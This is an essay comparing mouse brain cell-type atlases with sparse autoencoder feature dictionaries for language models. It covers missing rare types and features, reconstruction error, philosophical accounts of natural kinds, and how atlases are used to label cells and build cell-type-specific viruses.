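| 1 in 10 million | 14 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 140 | 4 | 98% | 21% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 470 | 13 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Even with enough cells, a type must differ from its neighbours in at least eight genes, or its cells will be grouped into a larger cluster and the type will go unrecognised. The sample was also not truly random. Sorting for neurons makes a rare neuron more likely to be sampled, but fragile cells are less likely to survive. If a fragile type's cells survive a tenth as often as others, a type with 1,400 cells in the brain is as hard to find as a sturdier one with 140.

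### What RNA does not record

Imaging recovers the positions that sequencing loses, but it measures fewer genes. Zhang and colleagues imaged about 8 million cells and measured about 1,100 genes in each. *Spatial atlas of the mouse central nervous system at molecular resolution* reports measurements of 1,022 genes in 1.09 million cells. It also estimates the activity of 11,844 genes by matching the imaged cells to sequenced ones, but these estimates can't show a local difference that the sequenced cells lack.

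Langlieb and colleagues instead used Slide-seq, which can detect RNA from any gene but collects it on beads 10 micrometres wide. One bead can pick up RNA from more than one cell, so software has to work out which mixture of clusters would produce the signal. The team placed 1,937 of their 4,998 clusters this way.

A transcriptome also doesn't record which neurons a cell connects to or when it fires during behaviour. Recent activity leaves a trace in gene expression, but the trace doesn't show what the neuron was responding to. If two groups of neurons had the same gene expression but different targets, the atlas would list them as one type. Langlieb and colleagues expect later work to add connections, shape and electrical behaviour. They also say that learning which clusters are fixed during development and which can change in adulthood will require data from other times of day and from animals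 facing different challenges.

### Concepts without a latent

Dictionaries have sampling gaps too. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on text resembling part of Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, but left out images and text formatted as a conversation with a user, although conversation is the model's main use. The latents still activated appropriately on images, so this gap may matter less than it seems.

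The larger gap concerns things that were in the text. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. To look for a latent for each borough, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the borough's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. A person then judged whether the automatic description of any of the five specifically identified that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a suitable latent could have ranked below the top five.

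Whether a concept has a latent depends strongly on how often it appears in the text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million working latents, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have an even chance.

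The GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have come up about 40 times. If the rule holds for this dictionary as well, its 15 million working latents would still be very unlikely to include one for that concept, which would be missing from the list despite being in the data, like the rare cell type.

Both lists can miss rare items, but for different reasons. A rare cell type gets its own cluster once the data include enough distinctive cells, no matter how many other types the brain has. A feature dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and one that helps on one token in a thousand reduces the average error far more than an equally strong one that helps on one in a million, so rarer features tend to be left out.

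Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect of frequency on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, using dictionaries of exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, it recovered 43%. Three other designs recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. (These three also failed when the features were equally common, so frequency isn't their only problem.)

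The same thing seems to happen with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on bird photographs had no latent for purple underparts, which were very rare among the birds. The paper also reports that an untrained autoencoder matched the labelled concepts better as it grew from 128 latents to 4,096, because it had more candidates, which is a reason for caution about rising coverage. Templeton and colleagues' test is harder to pass by luck, since it requires a fitting description as well as a match.

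Common concepts can be missing too. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. That combination works for reconstructing activations, but someone searching the dictionary for New York City would find no entry.

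### The unexplained part of an activation

A dictionary also leaves out part of nearly every activation, called the reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to predict it with a linear formula, which estimates each number in the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activation.

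Such a formula should work if the dictionary merely lacks some latents. If a model has a feature whose direction *d* is at right angles to everything in the dictionary, the error along *d* is *x*·*d*, a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. The formula predicted about half of the error overall, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. The error's squared length was even more predictable, with 70–95% of its variation explained in most layers.

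The other part, which the formula couldn't predict, is more troubling. In the middle layers that the researchers examined most closely, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. Suppose a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and half of that is predictable. If a larger dictionary reduces only the predictable half, the total can't fall below 15%. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

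Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of it unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. They conclude that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer undiscovered features. Omitting it still harmed the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. A better method of choosing latent strengths barely reduced the unpredictable part.

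These differences are modest, and the experiment started from a single dictionary. In other layers, the unpredictable part of the error shrank somewhat as dictionary size grew, so it may not be a fixed limit. Curved features could account for some of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that many failures blamed on sparse autoencoders come from reading latents one at a time when only a group of them describes the curve. That would explain why single entries are confusing, but it can't fully explain the unpredictable error, because a group that describes a curve well leaves little error.

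A high percentage of variance explained can hide how much a dictionary misses. In many models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the main direction, and the dictionaries missed 33% of that, or about 0.04% of the total. Across the models they measured, standard dictionaries missed 12–33% of the variance outside the main direction.

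The mouse atlas also leaves out how individual cells differ from their cluster's average. Some of that variation is measurement noise, since sequencing captures only a fraction of a cell's RNA. Measurement noise can't explain what a feature dictionary misses, because researchers record the model's activations exactly.

### Beyond a single layer

A dictionary for one site in a model does not describe how the model computed the activations at that site. Its latents may show what information attention moved there from earlier tokens, but not which tokens the information came from. The dictionary also does not record how one latent affects another at a later layer.

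Looking at more layers doesn't fully solve this. Templeton and colleagues suspect that models often spread a single feature over several layers, since little in training favors keeping it in one. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary there can capture the whole of a feature spread over those layers, but not of one that later layers help to represent. They expect similar mixing across attention heads, which work in parallel within the attention part of a layer. They also worry that interference, or accidental connections between features that share weights, would make it hard to tell which connections matter.

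A feature dictionary leaves out how features interact, much as a cell atlas leaves out how cells are wired together. But a model's developer has every weight, a level of access that Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe as impossible in biological systems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The difficulty is turning billions of known weights into an account of those interactions.

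### How to tell when a list is complete

Atlas builders can check whether sampling more cells still reveals new types. Langlieb and colleagues estimate that their sampling reached 90% saturation of cell type discovery, so taken literally, their 4,998 clusters would be part of a total of about 5,550. The later consensus atlas has 6,721, but that doesn't refute the estimate, because the two atlases separate clusters by different rules; the earlier one required three distinguishing genes. Saturation therefore shows only that a particular method has few new types left to find.

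Because a brain has a finite number of cells, researchers could in principle image every cell and check whether it closely matches a cluster in the atlas. If every cell did, the atlas would be unlikely to have missed a type in that animal. Neuroscientists could still disagree about where to divide the types, and would still have to study other animals and ages.

Nothing similar exists for a language model, because every new text produces more activations and there is no agreed total number of features. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of that total and did not know how they would recognise a complete set, "if that's even the right frame", but they thought they were probably orders of magnitude short. They believed that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

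Even zero reconstruction error would not prove that a dictionary is complete, since a dictionary with a latent for every activation would also achieve it. Checking for known concepts, as with the London boroughs, can prove that a dictionary is incomplete but not that it is complete, because the model may represent concepts that nobody thought to check for.

Some researchers no longer aim for completeness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work on specific safety problems, and measures its progress on test tasks. A dictionary used this way only has to contain the features relevant to the task.

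## Are cell types and features natural kinds?

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of whoever drew it up. Gold is a natural kind, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one piece can apply the result to every other piece. The things in a kitchen drawer are not a natural kind, and examining one of them reveals almost nothing about the rest. A list can name natural kinds even if it has gaps, as the periodic table did before chemists had found all the elements.

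Neuroscientists hope that cell types are natural kinds, like gold, and some interpretability researchers have similar hopes for features. But philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, so the entries in a list of cell types or features can count as natural kinds under one account but not another.

### Five accounts of natural kinds

Essentialism sets the strictest test for natural kinds. It requires the members of a kind to share an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines as a property or set of properties that is both necessary and sufficient for belonging to the kind. Gold's essence is its atomic number, since every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does. An essence should also explain the kind's other typical properties, such as gold's melting point. Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*,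 argue that biological kinds fail this test because variation is part of their nature. Physicists can treat all electrons as alike, but biologists can't ignore the differences between tigers, because natural selection acts on them.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account in 1988. He argued that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, meaning that their typical properties often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is required, so a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. In a species, one such mechanism is interbreeding, which spreads genes through the population.

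In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) argues that the properties of a kind must occur together stably, but that no mechanism needs to hold them together. He compares the properties to a clique of five friends. If you see three of them at a shopping centre, the other two are probably there too, whatever the reason. Up quarks, a kind of elementary particle, all have the same charge, spin and mass, and perhaps this is due to a law of nature rather than a mechanism.

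Slater calls this property cliquish stability. Suppose a kind has five typical properties. For many subsets of the five, a thing with all the properties in the subset must be likely to have most of the others. This must remain true in any other circumstances that are compatible with the laws of nature and relevant to the science in question. For example, doctors need to know whether a pattern would hold if a patient had reached the hospital sooner, but not whether it would hold if humans had evolved differently.

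In *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon set two conditions for a classification to pick out natural kinds. It must achieve the aims its makers have for it, and it must do so because of some aspect of the world, not merely because of human decisions. Microbiologists, for instance, sort bacteria by genetic markers because they want stable groups that other laboratories can recognize. The markers produce such groups, so the groups qualify, even though microbiologists didn't choose the markers to reveal a causal mechanism. The category "Canadian permanent resident" fails the second condition because a government decides who belongs, and no experiment could show that its definition was mistaken.

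Pluralists hold that the same things can be sorted correctly in several ways. A tiger belongs with house cats if the question is about ancestry, and with sharks if it is about predation. *The Use of Natural Kinds in Evolutionary Developmental Biology* (2013) takes this view from the perspective of a working biologist, and recommends choosing which kinds count as natural based on the question being asked. Conventionalists go further and hold that the boundaries between kinds exist only because people draw them.

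### The argument for cell types

Biologists learn a great deal about human muscle cells by studying those of mice. Slater (2013), in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, begins with this fact and asks what defines a cell type. Slater settled on a variant of Boyd's account. Doyle (2022), in *Cell types as species*, reports that Slater rejected two other answers. One was that each cell type has an essence, meaning an internal property that all and only its cells have and that explains what else they have in common. Slater held that there is no such property. The other was that a cell type is one large scattered individual, which is how many biologists now think of a species. Slater rejected this because the cells of a type lack the necessary connections in space and time.

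The argument is that a regulatory network keeps the properties of a cell type together, so what researchers learn from some cells of the type applies to others they haven't examined.

The first premise has good support, at least for broad types. Mukamel and Ngai (2019), in *Perspectives on defining cell types in the brain*, observe that gene expression, location, shape, connections and electrical behaviour require separate measurements but rarely vary independently. The Patch-seq studies found this for the main families of cortical inhibitory neurons, but much less clearly for the finest types.

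The second premise depends on transcription factors, which can regulate one another's genes and so make a pattern of gene expression stable. Suppose that two transcription factors, A and B, suppress each other. Let *a* and *b* be their amounts, and suppose that at every moment

*a* moves towards 10/(1 + *b*²), and *b* moves towards 10/(1 + *a*²).

This system has two stable states, one with *a* = 9.9 and *b* = 0.1 and the other with the two values swapped. If stress pushes a cell from the first state to *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, *b* starts to fall towards 10/26, or about 0.4. As *b* falls, *a* rises, and the cell returns to its original state. The cell recovers from any disturbance that leaves *a* larger than *b*, but one that makes *b* larger sends it to the other state, where it stays. The same genes can therefore support two cell types, each of which recovers from small disturbances.

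Mukamel and Ngai define a cell type as a self-stabilizing regulatory program. Its core consists mainly of transcription factors and chemical marks on the DNA. Expression of other genes, such as those that respond to a neuron's activity, can change temporarily but generally returns to the pattern the core maintains. The definition implies that altering the core should change a cell's type and that altering other genes should not. Some evidence supports the first part. A single transcription factor, Brn3, both establishes and maintains the identity of certain neurons in the medial habenula, a small structure deep in the brain. Researchers have also turned one type of cell into another by manipulating transcription factors.

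Mukamel and Ngai suggest calling a type "provisional" if the only evidence for it is molecular data from single cells, and "verified" once researchers know what stabilizes it. The work behind the mouse atlas did not test what stabilizes its 5,322 clusters, so they are provisional unless other studies have verified them. The atlas team did find that transcription factors distinguish the clusters especially well, as one would expect if regulatory networks produced them.

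Detlev Arendt and colleagues use similar biology to define cell types by their evolution. In their definition, which Doyle quotes, cells of the same type evolve together, partly independently of other cells, and are evolutionarily closer to one another than to other cells. Zeng explains that on this view a new type needs its own core regulatory complex, a set of transcription factors that coordinates its gene expression. *Evolutionary trends in the emergence of skeletal cell types* applies much the same idea to cells that build skeletons.

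Zeng and the neurobiologist Joshua Sanes proposed a competing definition, in which a neuronal type is a population of neurons whose properties are uniform and differ from those of other neurons. Arendt and colleagues object that a definition based on similarity can't distinguish an old type that has changed from an entirely new one. If a mouse has a neuron unlike any in a lizard, for example, it could be either. Zeng and Sanes had already argued that the data for an evolutionary definition are seldom available, so it is more realistic to classify cells within a species first and study their evolution afterwards.

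If either the regulatory or the evolutionary account is right, the third premise follows fairly naturally. When one network controls hundreds of genes, a few markers can predict much of the expression of the rest. If related species inherited the network from a common ancestor, predictions from one species should often hold in the other, as they do for muscle.

### Descent, shape and function

The argument assumes that a cell's various properties all give the same classification. Gross (2023), in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?*, notes that much of biology tacitly assumes this of structure, function and developmental descent, although it isn't obviously true.

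Different ways of classifying cells clearly give different results in some cases. *New hypotheses of cell type diversity and novelty* reports that the striped muscle cells of jellyfish and their relatives look like those of most other animals but evolved separately. In sea urchins, neurons can develop from either of two layers of the embryo. Descent can also be informative where gene expression is not. Doyle describes a study of developing blood in which sister cells had much more similar fates than pairs of cells with similar transcriptomes. Some mature neurons that connect to different targets have indistinguishable transcriptomes, because the genes that guided their growth are no longer active.

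A property-cluster account can tolerate some of this, since it doesn't require every member to have every property. Doyle offers a further defence borrowed from the study of species. When one species splits into two, the populations may start to look different before they stop interbreeding, or stop interbreeding before they look different. Everyone agrees that there is one species at the start and two at the end, but in between the answer depends on the criterion. If cell types diverge in a similar way, the criteria should agree on types that differ a lot and disagree on similar ones, which is roughly what the Patch-seq studies found.

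The sea urchin neurons don't fit this defence, because they have similar properties despite quite different origins. In such cases, biologists have to choose whether to define a type by shared ancestry or by shared properties. The choice matters less for the third premise, because biologists can use what they learn about one cell to predict the properties of others with the same regulatory network, however the cells came to have it.

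### Long-lasting states

Mukamel and Ngai's definition distinguishes a temporary state from a change of type by whether the cell returns to its earlier condition after a disturbance. But it doesn't specify how long to wait. The equations for A and B describe two stable conditions of one network, and they would be the same whether biologists called these conditions two types or two long-lasting states of one type. Oligodendrocytes pose a different problem for the definition because they mature through stages, so an immature one neither stays as it is nor returns to an earlier condition.

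Cell types are also less permanent than biologists once thought. According to Gross, researchers can return mature cells to a state from which they can develop into many other types, and something similar may happen naturally. This would refute an account that required types to be irreversible, but a property-cluster account only requires the properties to stay together in the circumstances that matter. Slater allows that some cell types may be stable in a body but not in a laboratory dish.

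The philosopher Carl Craver raises a more basic difficulty, which Slater discusses using liver cells. Two people's liver cells have separate copies of the regulatory machinery, so Boyd's account needs a rule for when two copies count as the same kind of mechanism. If the rule is that a further mechanism keeps each copy's parts together, the same question arises for that mechanism. If the rule is that the same proteins regulate each other in the same way, someone has to decide which differences between proteins matter, since the mouse and human versions of a protein usually differ slightly.

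Craver also argues that mechanisms don't come with a preferred level of detail. In the brain, a large family of inhibitory neurons may share one set of transcription factors, while additional ones distinguish its members. A biologist can lump these neurons together by their shared network or split them by the additional factors. Regulatory networks therefore don't settle whether the real types are subclasses, supertypes or clusters.

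### The species problem

Biologists have compared cell types to species since at least the 1970s, partly in the hope of learning from an older field. But biologists don't agree on how to define a species either, and Doyle cites one count of 34 species concepts. The analogy is also limited because the cells in one body share a genome, while different species have different genomes. All species fit into one history of life, but each animal's cells have a separate family tree that starts with a fertilized egg.

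Some biologists hope that single-cell data will avoid these disputes by allowing a classification free of theory. Taxonomists tried this in the 1960s under the name phenetics. They measured as many traits as possible and grouped organisms by overall similarity. Ereshefsky and Reydon explain that this failed because any two organisms are similar in indefinitely many ways, so researchers needed theory to choose which similarities to count. The mouse atlas also depends on judgement, but that is a problem only for someone who claims that it is free of theory.

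Biologists disagree about what a species is, but they still make reliable predictions about tigers. The species problem therefore casts more doubt on the idea that there is a single correct list of cell types than on the idea that entries on a good list support predictions.

### What would hold a feature together?

The same argument can be made about features once it is clear what the members of the kind are. The members of a cell type are cells, and the closest equivalent for a latent is the occasions on which it is active in a given model. These occasions can have in common the subject of the text, the direction of the activation, and the response of the model's later layers.

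On Slater's account, a cluster of properties can be stable even though each occasion lasts for only one token, because the properties need to tend to occur together, rather than persist in one thing. The five friends can leave the shopping centre after a minute and still be a clique. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied fits this account up to a point. Arabic script was about 600 times as common among the tokens that activated the latent as in the data as a whole, and the model predicted Arabic less well without the latent.

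That is evidence for the first premise. The second premise requires a counterpart to the regulatory network, and there are three obvious candidates.

During a language model's training, a change that weakens a useful link between Arabic text and Arabic predictions raises the loss, and later steps tend to repair the link. This is close to Boyd's idea of a homeostatic mechanism, but it stops when training stops. Afterwards, the weights stay the same only because nobody changes them. Training the autoencoder can also bind together properties that the language model handles separately, but any resulting stability belongs to the dictionary, not the model.

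If features have nearly perpendicular directions, later layers can read one with little interference from the others. This helps explain how a model can keep features apart, but not why a direction goes with a particular subject or effect. A direction chosen at random can be just as nearly perpendicular to the rest, so geometry alone doesn't determine which directions are features.

The weights of later layers causally connect a direction to the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives a reason to focus on this connection. It argues that explaining a network by its features treats them as representations, which are internal parts whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so guide behaviour. A direction that matches a subject perfectly would not be a representation in this sense if nothing later in the model used it.

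Use is the best of the three candidates, and researchers can test it by changing an activation and watching the output. But a successful test can mislead. Take the earlier example of a latent for French questions with direction (0.6, 0.8), in a model that represents French and questions separately. Adding 5 units of the latent adds 3 units of French and 4 of question. The model then produces French questions, as the latent's label would lead researchers to expect, even if its later layers use the two properties separately.

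A better test is whether the combination has an effect that neither part has alone. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer adds the two amounts, subtracts 5 and outputs zero if the result is negative. French alone gives 3 − 5 and question alone gives 4 − 5, so the output is 0 in both cases. Together they give 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. This neuron responds to the combination, which is some reason to count French questions as a unit for the model. One such neuron would be weak evidence, since almost any two properties probably interact somewhere in a large network. Many such neurons with related effects on the model's output would be much better evidence.

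### Which latents pass?

The latent for code errors is one of the best candidates for a natural kind, because its properties occur together and the model evidently uses its direction. But other latents also seem to represent errors, so this one may be only part of a larger kind.

Slater requires that many different selections of the properties predict the rest. The "starts with S" latent that missed the word "short" is at best a weak case, because a word that activates it probably starts with S, but a word that starts with S may not activate it. The feature may be a stronger case than the latent. Even on "short", the information, the direction and the effect were present together, and only the latent was inactive.

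Latents from networks with scrambled weights show why the choice of properties matters. A latent that responds to the word "file" very reliably links text to a direction, and it would easily pass Slater's test if the cluster included only those two properties. It fails once the cluster also includes sensible effects on the output, because the scrambled network has none. The latents for the days of the week raise a different problem, because the circle they form may be a better candidate for a kind than any one of the seven latents.

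### The "Einstein" latent

Leask and colleagues broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts such as science, Germany and fame, so it isn't atomic, but it could still be a natural kind. Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen and is still a standard example of a natural kind, because it has properties that a mixture of the two gases lacks. Whether the Einstein latent is a natural kind similarly depends on whether the combination does anything in the model that its parts don't.

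Einstein was an individual, not a kind, but the occasions on which a model processes a mention of him form a group. Texts about Einstein tend to involve physics, Germany and fame, so the first premise holds. But his biography already explains why these topics occur together. To count as a kind in the model, the group must also be unified by something inside the model.

Science, Germany and fame would also describe Max Planck, so these three parts can't be enough to make a model recall relativity and not quantum theory. The difference might come from another part that Leask and colleagues found, such as space, or from something their breakdown left out. The breakdowns left 45% of the variance unexplained on average. If the Einstein latent is typical, the remainder is roughly two thirds as long as the latent itself (√0.45 ≈ 0.67), so it could easily include something specific to Einstein.

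Researchers could add each part of the Einstein latent to an activation separately, then all the parts together, and measure how much more likely the model becomes to mention relativity in each case. If the joint effect were much larger than the sum of the separate ones, later layers would be responding to the combination. Researchers could also add only the remainder of the latent. If that alone brought up relativity, the latent would contain an Einstein component as well as the general ones. If neither happened, the Einstein latent would look like the "blue square" latent in Leask and colleagues' example, a shorthand for its parts that lowers the sparsity penalty.

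### Is stability enough without a mechanism?

Probably the most natural objection to treating cells and features alike is that cells maintain and reproduce themselves, and features do neither. But reproduction can't be what makes neuron types natural kinds, because mature neurons don't generally divide. According to Mukamel and Ngai, the characteristics that define a neuron's type seem to emerge only after the last cell division.

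A more serious difference is that a neuron's regulatory network can undo a disturbance, while nothing in a trained model restores a damaged weight. If natural kinds need mechanisms that actively hold their properties together, cell types qualify and features don't, at least after training.

Slater argues that kinds don't need mechanisms to hold their properties together. Having a mechanism isn't sufficient, because it can be unreliable. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a guest room, but if the wiring is bad, the room may not stay warm. A mechanism isn't necessary either. Two species of fruit fly can look almost identical without interbreeding, and Slater suggests that they may still share their traits because nothing has disturbed what they inherited. A finished model's weights are stable for much the same reason.

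The opposing view is that a pattern without an underlying reason is no basis for prediction. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagines a roulette wheel, known to be fair, that has landed on red fifty times in a row. It would be foolish to bet on red because of this. Slater agrees, but thinks the run is useless for prediction because it could very easily have gone otherwise. On this account, a pattern that would survive changes in circumstances is a good basis for prediction whether or not anything further explains it. Martinez (2017), in *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds*, disagrees, arguing that a kind's usefulness depends on something that binds its properties together.

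Experiments can partly address the dispute for latents. Researchers can change the text or the activation in thousands of ways and see whether the cluster survives, which is much harder to do with species. A latent whose cluster survived all these changes would be quite unlike Peacocke's wheel. But the results would apply to one set of weights, and further training could break the cluster. That may not matter to someone monitoring a single finished model, but general claims about language models require features that also survive retraining, and many latents don't reappear even when only the random seed changes.

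### Real representations

A latent can be stable and have real effects while researchers are wrong about what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* asks whether language models represent causal facts about things in the world or only the grammar of words and the patterns in which they occur. A latent such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" would be active on the same sentences in either case. Its activity on pictures of the bridge is some evidence that it represents more than a string of words. The Arabic latent could represent either the language or the script, and testing it on Persian text, which uses a version of the same script, would help to distinguish them.

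Realists about features expect a model to have definite features that a dictionary can get right or wrong. Others doubt that there is a single right level at which to look for them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the field's competing uses of "feature" as a sign of disagreement about the right level of analysis, not just of loose terminology. It notes that neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits are alike in that researchers can intervene on them.

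A pluralist can accept all four, much as a biologist can group cells by descent for one purpose and by function for another. But some descriptions are still better than others. If someone predicts that removing a latent will damage the model's Arabic and it doesn't, the prediction is wrong at any level of analysis. The 2025 paper cautions realists that some apparent obstacles may come from how researchers choose to explain a network. The failure to find a unique set of atomic features could be one of these, since it is a failure only if models have such a set.

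### What each account implies

| Account | Cell types | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | Mostly fail, though some worm neurons come close | Pass only by definition |
| Homeostatic clusters | Pass where experiments have found the network that maintains them | Fail after training, unless use by later layers counts as a mechanism |
| Stable clusters | Broad types pass; the finest clusters are uncertain | Some pass within one model, fewer across models |
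| Grounded functionality | Pass if they let researchers find the same cells again | Pass or fail by task |
| Pluralism | One good classification among several | One good description among several, if its predictions hold |

*Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations* reports that in the worm *C. elegans*, each mature type of neuron has its own combination of homeodomain proteins, a family of transcription factors. All and only the neurons of a type have its combination, which also helps to explain their other properties, so it looks a lot like an essence. But the paper also notes that the level of a gene's RNA doesn't always predict what a regulatory program does. Mukamel and Ngai add that a neuron's position or connections may sometimes help to maintain its identity, in which case the essence would not lie entirely within the cell.

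A latent has an exact condition for membership, which no cell type has. The encoder computes a score, and the latent is active if the score is high enough. Gross recalls John Locke's distinction between nominal and real essences. A nominal essence is the set of features by which people recognize a kind, such as gold's colour and weight, and a real essence is the underlying structure that produces those features. The encoder's formula is a nominal essence that settles every case, but it doesn't explain why the text that activates a latent, the latent's direction and its effect go together.

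Being man-made doesn't count against latents under Ereshefsky and Reydon's account, which accepts kinds of artefact as natural kinds because people can form hypotheses about a machine and turn out to be wrong. Whether a classification succeeds then depends on its aim. A dictionary meant to give a complete and unique list of a model's atomic features fails in the same way as phenetics, but one meant to find a direction that changes how a model handles code errors can succeed. An atlas meant to help laboratories find the same cells again works well for the groups of the basal ganglia and less well for the clusters below them.

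People chose the mouse atlas's threshold of 150 and the size of every dictionary, and those choices affect where the borders lie and how many entries there are. A conventionalist can cite this, but evidence can still overturn an entry. The mouse team discarded clusters that it couldn't find in images of intact brain, and an experiment on a model can refute a latent's label. By contrast, the Canadian government defines who is a permanent resident, so nobody could discover in the same way that it was wrong.

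## What brain cell atlases make possible

An atlas can be useful even if many of its finest clusters are not natural kinds. Laboratories use atlases to name the cells in new data, to build viruses that act on one kind of neuron, and to find out which cells a disease destroys. Each use depends on something the atlas doesn't contain, and critics argue that the missing part is most of what neuroscientists want to know.

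### Naming the cells in new data

*Annotation Comparison Explorer (ACE)* points out that most studies of single brain cells still define their own cell types. One laboratory's "inhibitory 7" may be the same kind of neuron as another's "cluster 12", but a reader can't tell from the names. ACE is a tool for working out which names correspond, both in healthy brains and in Alzheimer's disease.

Laboratories can avoid the problem by using an existing classification from the start. MapMyCells, free software from the Allen Institute, compares each new cell's gene expression with that of the types in a reference atlas. Johansen and colleagues used it to carry over labels from earlier atlases when they built the basal ganglia atlas. It gave each cell its most likely label at several levels, such as class, subclass and group, with confidence scores that the team used to discard doubtful matches. According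 to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*, MapMyCells works with any hierarchical taxonomy after a little preparation. Labels are much less reliable for clusters than for broader groups, so users can stop at a level where the matches are good.

With a label, researchers can also look up what others have measured in cells of the same type. Someone who has only sequenced a neuron from the mouse cortex can find out where its type lies and, from Patch-seq data, how such neurons are shaped and how they fire. This information describes typical members of the type, so it can be wrong about the particular neuron.

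Some experiments would be very hard to interpret without a reference atlas. In Perturb-seq, researchers disturb different genes in different cells and sequence the cells to see what changed. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* did this across the whole mouse brain and used MapMyCells to identify the cells. To check MapMyCells, the researchers cut five large regions out of the brains of two mice and gave the nuclei from each region their own barcode. The software mostly assigned the nuclei to types that belong in or near the region they came from. This is good evidence for the broad labels, but the check could not detect a nucleus assigned to the wrong cluster within the right region.

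Before researchers can use an atlas to label cells measured with a different instrument, they have to correct for the differences between instruments. *Selective collateralization of transcriptomically distinct neurons organizes visual-stream output* studied neurons in the mouse visual cortex with BARseq, which detects some genes more easily than sequencing does and others less easily. If a gene averaged 10 molecules per cell in the atlas but 2 in the new data, the researchers multiplied its atlas values by 0.2. They then found the 15 atlas cells most similar to each new cell and gave the new cell the most common label among them. The atlas supplied names for the neurons, but the researchers had to measure where the neurons' axons branch, which is the study's main subject.

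### From a cell type to a virus

To watch or control one type of cell in a living animal, researchers need more than a label for it. They need to switch on a gene of their choice in that type but not in its neighbours. They can do this with enhancers, short stretches of DNA that do not code for proteins but activate genes when the right transcription factors attach to them. Different cell types contain different transcription factors, so an enhancer can be active in one type and inactive in the rest.

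Furlanis, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *An enhancer-AAV toolbox to target and manipulate distinct interneuron subtypes*, describe how they found enhancers for inhibitory neurons of the cortex and one kind of neuron in the striatum:

1. They looked for accessible DNA. A cell packs away much of its DNA, but an enhancer in use has to be open to proteins. A method called ATAC-seq detects the open stretches, and the team applied it to about 20,000 mouse nuclei.
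2. They grouped the nuclei by which stretches were open, and used known marker genes to work out which cell type each group was.
3. They picked stretches that were open in one type and mostly closed in the others.
4. They placed each candidate next to the gene for a red fluorescent protein and packed both into an adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus that can carry a small amount of DNA. Its outer shell allowed it to pass from the blood into the brain.
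5. They injected the virus into mice, waited three weeks and checked which cells glowed.

Once an enhancer works, researchers can replace the fluorescent protein that labels the cell type with another protein. One option lights up when the neuron is active, which lets researchers record from that type. Another makes the neuron fire when light shines on it, a technique called optogenetics.

Specificity and sensitivity describe how well such a virus works. Suppose it labels 100 cells, 80 of which belong to the target type, in an area that contains 200 cells of that type. Its specificity is 80%, because 80 of the 100 labelled cells are the target type, and its sensitivity is 40%, because it labelled 80 of the 200 target cells. An experimenter who wants to know what a cell type does needs both to be high.

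Furlanis and colleagues found seven enhancers. The hardest test was separating basket cells from chandelier cells, two kinds of inhibitory neuron in the *Pvalb* family. Of nine candidates, one worked well for basket cells and another for chandelier cells. About 82% of the cells labelled by the basket virus expressed *Pvalb*. In the upper layers, where most chandelier cells lie, 73% of the cells labelled by the chandelier virus did.

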